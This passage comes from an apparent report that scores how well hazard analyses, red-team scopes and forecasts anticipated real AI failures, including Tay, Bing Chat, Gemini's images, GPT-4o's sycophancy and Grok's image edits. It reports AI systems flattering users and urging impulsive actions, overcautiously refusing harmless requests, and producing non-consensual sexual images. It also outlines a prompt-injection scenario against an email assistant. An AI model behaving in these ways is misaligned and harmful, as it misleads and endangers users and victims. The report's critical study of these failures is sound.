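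The later steps were more selective. The researchers proposed a dashboard for monitoring the app, then examined the proposal and found that nothing in it ensured anyone would look at the dashboard. They could then add a procedure before building the dashboard.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that the safety frameworks of the companies developing the most advanced models described expert workshops and internal discussions, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent working inside such a company and concluded that the method can reveal causes that unstructured discussion may miss. Because the deployment was hypothetical, there were no incidents to compare with the results.

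### Google's pilot

The evidence from ordinary software is more concrete. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. The pilot team judged that finding the defects at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

This is a good result for a small amount of work, if the judgement is right. But the judgement was made after the incidents, about a system that already existed, and an engineer who knows how a service failed can recognise the cause in a description that would have attracted little attention beforehand. The figure is also given without the total number of incidents, and four would be excellent coverage of five incidents but poor coverage of forty. It also leaves out how many harmless defects Google would have had to fix to prevent those four.

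### A partly blind test in nuclear power

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, came closer to a fair test. Its members had complained that traditional failure analysis worked less well for digital controls. Ray Torok of EPRI explained one reason at a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hearing, recorded in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). An engineer may know every way a check valve can fail, but cannot say what a failure would do to the plant without knowing where the valve is. Similarly, an engineer cannot say what a language model's failure would do if a company has yet to put the model into a product.

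EPRI compared six hazard analysis methods, including STPA and two forms of FMEA. According to an NRC account of a later meeting, EPRI concluded that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several.

In part of the comparison, the analysts worked blind on a real reactor design, not knowing that an accident had already happened at a plant of that design. Teikari reports that only STPA produced a scenario for the accident. John Thomas also calls it a blind test in slides published by the NRC (2018), which describe a cooling pump driven by a steam turbine. The analysts had identified that opening the turbine's regulating valve further could push the equipment beyond its limits.

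Blinding removes the main weakness of Google's pilot, because the analysts could not steer their analysis towards an accident they did not know about. The test is therefore unusually good evidence that STPA can find a real hazard that other methods miss, but it covers only one accident, and another method might have done better on a different one. Both accounts also come from the method's developers. Teikari relies on an introduction to STPA by Leveson and colleagues, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

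STPA also found more than other methods in other comparisons, though the results were less dramatic. Teikari describes a thesis by Song, who applied STPA to a shutdown system at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant that others had already analysed with FMEA. Song found more hazards, but none of the additional ones was particularly significant. For a Japanese cargo spacecraft, analysts using STPA found every cause in an earlier fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to one unwanted event). They also found delayed commands and feedback, which the fault tree lacked.

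Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, introduced 59 of the regulator's staff to STPA. The participants found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had missed. This is again some confirmation, though Thomas led the work and a design flaw does not always lead to an accident. The staff also worried that the quality of an analysis depends on the analysts' skill, which the NRC had no criteria for judging. In separate work, NRC staff examined six versions of the alternative, FMEA, for software and found no sound technical basis for requiring any of them.

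Williams and Clark combined a fault tree with STPA to analyze an imaginary plant. The fault tree alone gave 36 combinations of equipment failures that would stop the main supply of water to the steam generators. Adding the unsafe control actions from STPA raised the total to 256, of which 100 involved no equipment failure. Nobody knows how many of the 220 extra combinations could really happen, so the larger total does not prove that the combined method forecasts better. But the combined analysis also showed that eight of the 18 digital components could not contribute to this loss, so engineers could concentrate on the other ten.

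These studies show that STPA identifies additional hazards, some of them real. None measures what share of later accidents it would have predicted, so they give no figure comparable to the roughly 60% coverage that hospital teams achieved with FMEA.

### The Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it never predicted her path correctly. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

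The software also waited one second after recognising an emergency before responding, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. Uber relied on the person behind the wheel to prevent a crash, but she was looking at her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two to one.

Investigators found that Uber's test division had no formal safety plan and inadequate procedures for assessing risk. There is no published list of hazards to score, so the outcome codes have to rest on the design and the company's rules. The code "outside the scope of the assessment" best fits pedestrians away from crosswalks. "Not imagined" would be too generous, because everyone knows that people cross roads in such places, and an assessor could have checked public statistics before Uber bought a car and seen that most American pedestrian deaths happen away from junctions.

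Operator inattention was "foreseen but misjudged". Uber banned phones and pointed cameras at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The company knew about the hazard but trusted its safeguards too much, as did the mining companies whose water treatment failed.

STPA would probably have helped with the operator, since the diagram would have shown a person who had to take over within seconds and had almost nothing to do until then. It would have helped less with the pedestrian. Analysts would have had to ask when the car might brake too late, but they would have needed accident statistics or someone who had watched the road to come up with the answer "when someone crosses in the middle of the block".

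### The Cruise robotaxi

In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. According to the engineering consultants who examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

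Cruise planned for its cars to stay still after some collisions and clear the road after others, which is sensible if the car can tell them apart. In STPA's terms, pulling over is a control action that becomes unsafe when someone is under the car. Cruise has not published enough of its hazard analysis to show whether anyone had recorded this hazard. On the available evidence, "foreseen but misjudged" is the best code, because the company had planned for the general situation but overestimated the software's ability to recognise it. If internal documents showed that nobody had thought of a trapped person, "not imagined" would fit the specific hazard better.

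When Cruise recalled the software of its 950 cars, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is one every one to ten years for a fleet driving 10 million miles a year. Road tests of a few hundred thousand miles would almost certainly not reveal such a hazard. A team with only a diagram could find it by asking where a pedestrian might be after a collision, though that question is much easier to think of in hindsight.

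### Recalls of medical devices

Medical regulators keep systematic records of device recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, covers 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had issued 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

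Recalls were more common among devices whose manufacturers had reported no clinical validation, meaning tests of the device's performance on patients or their data. Most AI devices reach the American market through a procedure that requires the manufacturer to show similarity to an existing device, often without a clinical trial. Testing before sale may have caught faults that otherwise led to recalls, but the study can't prove this, because manufacturers that skip validation may also be less careful in other ways.

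The 43% figure probably exaggerates how early the problems appear, because the FDA had authorised many of the devices only recently and their later recalls had not happened yet. A recall also does not necessarily mean that anyone was harmed. It may require only a software update, and the fault may lie in a part of the device unrelated to AI.

The recalls cannot be given outcome codes because the manufacturers' hazard analyses are confidential. A wrong diagnosis is an obvious hazard for a diagnostic device, so "not imagined" would rarely be believable, but a manufacturer could have misjudged how often it would happen or for which patients. The FDA normally receives a risk analysis with an application to sell such a device, and it also receives the recall notices. Its staff could match the two and calculate coverage for dozens of AI products, using forecasts that the manufacturers wrote before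 the first sale.

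## What red teams were asked to look for, and what users found

Hazard analysts list what could go wrong, and red teams then try to make some of it happen. Red teams work to a scope set beforehand, which can later be compared with the problems users ran into. Several developers have described both their preparations and the failures that followed, but they mostly did so after the failure, when a company has reason to stress how carefully it prepared and how hard the problem was to foresee.

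### How a team writes a scope

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team chooses its targets. The team starts from the damage a product could do and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. It narrows the choice by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, a small model that cannot read encoded text doesn't need tests with encoded instructions, and a model that summarises patient records needs much more testing than the same model used for creative writing.

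The team then describes each test in five parts. For an assistant that summarises email, these might be:

- the system, which is the assistant together with the mailbox it can read;
- the actor, a scammer;
- the method, which is to send a message containing hidden instructions;
- the weakness, which is that the model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from text in an email;
- the impact, such as a harmful link in the summary.

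With only a proposal, a team can describe the system, the actor and the impact, and guess at the methods. It can't identify most of the weaknesses until it has a model, unless it plans to build on an existing one.

A scope also limits the testing. Suppose Amsterdam planned a chatbot to answer welfare applicants' questions. Each choice below would be reasonable but would leave something out.

| Decision | A reasonable choice | What it leaves untested |
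|---|---|---|
| Threats | People who try to trick the chatbot into revealing private data | An honest applicant who gets bad advice |
| Testers | The city's security staff | Questions that only someone on benefits would think to ask |
| Session length | Ten questions | What happens after an hour of conversation |
| Languages | Dutch and English | Answers in Turkish or Arabic |
| What counts as a failure | Insulting or illegal text | A polite answer that gives the wrong deadline |

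The city could not test everything. Five threats, four kinds of user, three session lengths and six languages make 360 combinations. At 40 minutes each, trying every combination once would take 240 hours. One trial of each would not be enough either, because a generative model can answer the same question differently each time. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, it ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Software can automate much of this work, but people still have to decide which failures it should check for.

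### Why omissions tend to stay untested

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that testers often find problems outside their instructions. It examines six early exercises, five run by AI companies and one at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Developers often gave broad instructions, such as to find "harmful" behaviour, in the hope that testers would explore many risks. But crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that take longer to bring about may have gone untested.

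Experts had more time, and in two of the six cases the red-teaming lasted six or seven months. They chose different risks and explored them in more depth, but the choice of risks depended on which experts the company had invited. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone agrees on, such as leaking private data.

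The exercises were still worth doing, because in all six, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. None of the six led the developer to withhold the model, and it was often hard to tell from the published results whether the developer had dealt with the problems.

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most safety research assumes someone is attacking the system, but an ordinary user can also trigger harmful output by accident, which they consider probably worse. Their team has posed as people who were grieving, seeking mental health advice or thinking of harming themselves. In January 2025 they were still working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the replies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues more broadly that testers concentrate on technical flaws in models and neglect the wider system.

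Some omissions do little damage. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, then tested them in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well. The models' refusals carried over to those languages surprisingly well. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not assume that this holds for languages with less training text, and a team can find out only by including those languages in its red-teaming scope.

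### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reports that within 24 hours, pranksters from the message boards 4chan and 8chan had started offensive conversations with it, and that Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages of its own. Microsoft then shut the chatbot down.

Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, wrote that the company had "prepared for many types of abuses" but had made a critical oversight for this attack. He did not say what the oversight was. The best code is "foreseen but misjudged", because Microsoft expected abuse and overestimated its defences. The attack might instead belong under "not imagined", but readers can't check this because Microsoft did not publish its list of expected abuses.

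### GPT-3

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Its main worry was political deception, which had also been one reason it withheld the full GPT-2 a year earlier. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says the company first designed its rules and monitoring around the risks that it and outside researchers had predicted, such as misleading political content.

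Over two years, OpenAI caught and stopped hundreds of people or groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some were producing spam for dubious medical products, and others were role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI says it had not anticipated some of the misuse, and had anticipated some but not expected it to be so common. The first kind is "not imagined" and the second "foreseen but misjudged", but the company doesn't say which examples are of which kind.

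The original worry also led OpenAI to limit how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot later suggested that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger.

This evidence isn't enough to call political deception a false alarm. OpenAI was reviewing customers' plans and watching for this misuse, which may have driven propagandists away or led them to hide. It also gave no counts by type of misuse, so outsiders can't tell how far its priorities differed from what it found.

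### Bing Chat

Microsoft prepared much more thoroughly for Bing Chat, a chatbot built on GPT-4 that it added to its search engine in February 2023. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company and OpenAI began red-teaming GPT-4 without any safeguards in late summer 2022. Experts from several fields then tested Bing itself over many rounds, mainly to learn how someone could exploit it. Other testers looked for faults without acting as attackers.

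Within days of the launch, users reported hostile and bizarre replies. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot said it loved him and claimed that he was unhappily married. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, its review of the first week, that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and that the model could take on the tone of the user's questions. People were using the chatbot for entertainment, which Microsoft said it "didn't fully envision", and a few had talked to it for two hours.

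Microsoft soon limited chats to five exchanges. It reported in an update to *The new Bing & Edge* that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A team that ran 100 typical conversations would have had a 37% chance of seeing none that long (0.99 to the power of 100). A red team can instead ask a few testers to keep talking for two hours.

For that reason, the defence from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, is unconvincing. Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, quotes him as saying that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott also said that most users' chats during testing had been shorter and more focused than Roose's. That explains why nobody had noticed the problem, but it does not show that the problem was impossible to find in testing.

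There may also have been earlier signs. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, describes a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, quoting similar insults from an earlier version of the chatbot. Mollman could not confirm that the quoted replies were genuine. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised more training before the integration. The warning, as reported, was general and did not mention long conversations.

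The long conversations best fit the category "outside the scope of the assessment", though no published document shows that Microsoft left them out deliberately. If the Indian complaint was genuine and reached the people in charge, "foreseen but not acted on" would be a fairer category. Microsoft did limit the damage by releasing Bing Chat first to people on a waiting list, and it changed the product within two weeks.

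### Gemini's images

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot a feature for generating images of people. According to the company's later explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google had tuned the feature to avoid failures already seen in other image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. It also wanted variety, so that a user who asked for football players would not get people of only one ethnicity.

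The tuning did not account for requests where showing a variety of people was wrong. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got some images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the model from generating images of people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better evaluations and red-teaming (Michigan Public, 2024).

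Google had foreseen that Gemini's pictures might show too narrow a range of people, but its remedy created another hazard. A standard bias test could have made the remedy look good. Microsoft's test for gender bias, for example, used prompts that left gender open, such as "a secretary" and "a boss", and a generator that adds variety to everything would do well on them. To catch Gemini's problem, testers also needed prompts in which the user or the historical setting determined who should appear.

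The code "not imagined" is provisional for the second hazard, because Raghavan says what the tuning missed but not whether anyone at Google had raised the possibility. STPA analysts ask what happens if someone takes an action in the wrong circumstances. If Google's team had asked that about its safeguard, the historical pictures would have been a fairly obvious answer.

### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI has described its failure with GPT-4o in more detail than any of these companies. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health.

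The problem came from the last stage of training. In this stage, the model writes answers, a training program scores them using several "reward signals", and the model shifts towards answers that score well. The signals cover several qualities, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and newer data.

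Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An analyst who examined the changes one at a time, as in FMEA, could easily have approved all of them.

Before release, the update went through several checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
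| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful in use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not turned that research into a release test. It reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product.

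The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some worried about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and released the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because people tend to like being agreed with, so a more flattering model can get better ratings. OpenAI had used ratings to train the model and then used them again to help decide whether the training had worked. Average ratings had been just as unhelpful with Bing Chat, whose users gave 71% of its answers a thumbs-up in the week when its worst replies made the news.

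By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure could affect many people.

The gap in testing is best coded as "foreseen but not acted on", because the company knew of the hazard but no release decision depended on measuring it. Someone who gives more weight to the reward signal that had restrained sycophancy could argue for "foreseen but misjudged". Testers said the model felt slightly off, which is too vague to count as a forecast but was enough to justify another week of testing. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and that behavioural problems can block a launch.

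### The yea-sayer effect

Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues had named this hazard four years earlier in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), which sorted the dangers of chatbots into three kinds. In the "instigator" effect, also named after Tay, the chatbot produces harmful content itself. In the "yea-sayer" effect, it goes along with something harmful the user has said. In the "impostor" effect, it gives unsafe advice when the user's safety depends on the answer, such as in response to a question about medicines.

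Most of their examples of yea-saying involve a chatbot that agrees with sexist or racist remarks. They also warned that a chatbot might agree with a user who talks of self-harm, and noted that people can be especially open with chatbots about their mental health. They imagined a companion chatbot that always tells people what they most want to hear, and asked whether governments would need to regulate it like a drug.

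Two observations by Dinan and colleagues could have improved the release tests for GPT-4o. Researchers usually judged chatbots by how human or engaging they seemed, and Dinan and colleagues objected that these measures don't directly account for safety. They also pointed out that a reply such as "I agree with you!" is harmful only because of what came before it. A tester who reads replies one at a time would miss the harm.

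This was a good forecast of the type of hazard, but it gave no probability or date and did not predict that training on users' ratings would make the behaviour worse. Dinan and colleagues could also study existing chatbots, so they were not working from a proposal alone. Still, OpenAI could have taken a test for agreement with harmful statements directly from their paper.

### Allegations of harm to vulnerable users

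OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT behaved badly after the April update, but has not published a count of the people harmed. The update was in use for about five days, so it cannot have caused most of the harm that people have since attributed to ChatGPT. For example, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide, but he died two weeks before the update.

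Many more lawsuits followed. In IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026), the parents of Bowen Wan allege that GPT-4o gave their daughter a plan to stop taking her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, another mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's suicide. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man's claim that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

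State governments then sued OpenAI too, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. The eight attorneys general allege that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT too agreeable and had it imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others. Texas sued later that month over the protection of children, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026).

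All of these are allegations, and the eight October suits are not independent evidence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* shows that, late in 2026, families were still waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible at all.

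OpenAI points to safeguards such as parental controls and reminders to take a break. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' examples may all date from before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that the current version may be no safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, has concluded that some of the new protections do not work as intended. Its conclusion is evidence that a hazard remains, but does not show how many people have been harmed.

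It is much harder to show that a chatbot caused harm than to show how it behaved. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will be in crisis whatever the chatbot does, and a disturbing transcript does not show what would have happened without the chatbot. Researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or who used more and less agreeable versions.

The states also claim that the harms were foreseeable. They are right about the general hazard, which Dinan and colleagues had described in 2021 and journalists had raised again in 2023 over Snap's My AI. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. But the company says that people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much less a year before the April update, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. If so, "foreseen but misjudged" fits the hazard, because OpenAI tested for dangerous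 answers but underestimated how much people would come to depend on ChatGPT. Whether the same code applies to any particular death depends on facts the courts have yet to decide.

### Grok's image editing

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also works inside the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs other people had posted so that the women in them appeared to be wearing bikinis or almost nothing. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, and some of them showed children.

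The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers all sexualised images, so it does not show how many people had their pictures altered without consent. In January 2026, X first limited Grok's image feature to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

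The Consumer Federation of America and other organisations had warned of this abuse in August 2025, after xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting. They publicly asked American regulators to investigate, and Reuters reported in January 2026 that their letter had described xAI as one small step away from a torrent of non-consensual deepfakes. The warning came about four months before the abuse, but it concerned a product already on sale.

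"Foreseen but not acted on" is therefore the best code. It is unclear from the letter what xAI's own testers looked for, and the company may have relied on filters that failed, in which case the code would be "foreseen but misjudged". "Not imagined" would be hard to defend because students at the Spanish school had used an app for the same purpose in 2023.

### What a proposal would have revealed

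In each case, someone could have identified part of the hazard before there was a model to test. The rest depended on how the finished system behaved or on how many people misused it.

| Case | Hazard a scope could have named from the proposal | What needed a working model or real users |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Strangers will try to teach a public, learning chatbot to be abusive | Which attack would get past the defences |
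| GPT-3 | Spammers will want cheap text | How common each kind of misuse would be |
| Bing Chat | Some people will talk to it for hours | That its tone would go wrong after about 15 questions |
| Gemini images | A rule that adds variety will misfire on historical requests | That the model would also start refusing harmless requests |
| GPT-4o | A chatbot trained on users' approval may flatter them | That several useful changes would combine to make this much worse |
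| Grok | People will sexualise photographs of others | How often the safeguards would fail |

Only GPT-4o and Grok have public, dated documents that clearly described the hazard before the failure. The middle-column entries for Tay, Bing Chat and Gemini are reconstructions made in hindsight. The dated forecasts for GPT-3 mostly concerned a different misuse from the one that occurred.

We also can't calculate coverage or count false alarms from these six cases, because none of the companies has published the full list of failures its testers looked for. Like the impact-assessment cases, these six are well known because something went wrong.

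Feffer and colleagues want red teams to disclose the significant risks they knowingly did not test. A team could start that list at the proposal stage, next to the scope, with entries such as "no conversations longer than 30 minutes" or "no users in distress". This would make future scopes easier to score. Someone outside the team could also object before release, and if the product later failed in one of those ways, the developer could not call the failure unimaginable.

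## Forecasts of AI misuse and danger, scored

Companies rarely publish the failures their red teams look for, but many people have published dated forecasts about the dangers of AI. A scorer can check these for warnings that never came true and hazards that arrived years earlier or later than expected. The forecasters could study existing models, so they had more evidence than a team with only a proposal. But most of them were forecasting AI in general, so they had to guess what developers and criminals everywhere would do.

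### The malicious use report of 2018

In February 2017, a workshop in Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. In the resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, by about February 2023. They gave no probabilities and warned that some of their scenarios might never happen. Scoring the scenarios as firm predictions is therefore slightly unfair, but they are the most specific part of the report.

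| Scenario from 2018 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Software writes phishing messages tailored to each victim | In 2019 OpenAI found people discussing this but no working tools; fraud and scams later became a common type of AI incident | Right, though the timing is unclear |
| Attackers imitate a real person's voice | In January 2024 a cloned Joe Biden phoned voters in New Hampshire | Right, though this case came 11 months after the five years ended |
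| AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws | Recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026 | Right, but the surge came about three years late |
| Criminals use such tools to infect hundreds of millions of devices and demand ransoms | No known outbreak of this kind and size | False alarm so far |
| Realistic fake videos show leaders saying things they never said | Such videos circulated in the 2024 elections, with little visible effect | Right about the technique |
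| A cleaning robot recognises a finance minister and explodes | No known case | False alarm so far |

Malicious use was a well-chosen subject, since it accounts for a large share of the incidents that Rao and colleagues examined. But the report's general predictions are hard to score, because it said attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace unless people developed adequate defences. If attacks had stayed the same, anyone could have credited the defences instead of counting the prediction as wrong.

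Even a prediction with a deadline can be impossible to settle. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected someone to use AI in attacks within 12 months. They also point out that it is rarely clear whether a successful phishing campaign was carried out by AI, simple automation or a person.

The report's worst misjudgement concerned pornographic "deepfakes", which people began making with face-swapping software and posting on Reddit in late 2017, while the report was being written. It covers them in one paragraph about media platforms, as an early sign that people would stop trusting video, and does not discuss the harm to the people whose faces appeared. The fake nudes at the Spanish school and Grok's millions of sexualised images show how large that harm became. This forecast is scored "foreseen but misjudged" because the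 report identified the technique but connected it with the wrong victims.

### Withholding GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model in four sizes. It released only the smallest because of a similar worry, that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or produce abusive posts automatically. It released the next two sizes in May and August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI had already trained all four, so it only had to forecast what people would do with them.

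*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the meantime OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. The company found people discussing misuse, and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than it had thought.

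Withholding the model may have prevented some misuse, but probably not much. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest one, so a determined attacker had an alternative. But governments' private use wouldn't appear on public forums, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It is fair to call the forecast a false alarm for the kinds of misuse that OpenAI could observe.

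The warning might also have been early rather than wrong. Solaiman and colleagues expected the danger to grow once someone offered an easy-to-use public service for generating text, though they could not say when. OpenAI itself launched such a service the next year, with GPT-3, and people misused it.

This false alarm did fairly little harm. Developers who wanted the largest model for tasks such as completing code or correcting grammar had to wait nine months. But a city that cancels a useful service because of a false alarm may never learn what benefits the service would have brought.

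### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Many people feared AI misinformation before the 2024 elections. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked that fear in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* by examining all 78 cases that the magazine WIRED collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams.

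Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each deceptive case. In a count they cite of misinformation about the American election, "cheap fakes", such as a video slowed down to make a candidate seem to slur her words, were seven times as common as AI-generated content. In their view, the difficulty is getting misinformation to people and persuading anyone who doesn't already agree, and producing it was never the main obstacle.

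The cost of making a single fake by hand is a weak argument against a hazard that depends on volume, because 10,000 fakes at $300 each would cost $3 million by hand and very little with AI. But the records don't show fakes in such numbers. Another list of election deepfakes, which began in September 2023, has 133 entries. Both lists probably miss many cases, especially in private messages, and neither measures how many people believed the fakes.

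Kapoor and Narayanan predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, so they had a reason to read the evidence as supporting their prediction. They also deserve credit for making a public forecast that turned out well.

Some forecasts of harm from deepfakes may have failed partly because the harm was prevented. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the fake Biden call took 20 minutes and cost $1 to create, and that nobody repeated it. The consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which may have discouraged imitators. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that political consultants, influencers and other creators often made their use of AI obvious or promotional, to limit legal consequences and damage to their reputations. If the law did deter people, a forecaster who assumes that deepfakes are harmless could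 be wrong about a country that doesn't enforce similar laws.

### Biology: one forecast too slow, another too high

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a 2028 epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%. The participants then answered again, assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

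Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was at least five years too late. There had been earlier signs. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert on the test.

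The experts' estimates of the epidemic risk itself are much harder to check. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates.

Forecasts about a trial of practical laboratory work could be checked sooner, and this time forecasters expected too much of AI. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters beforehand how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

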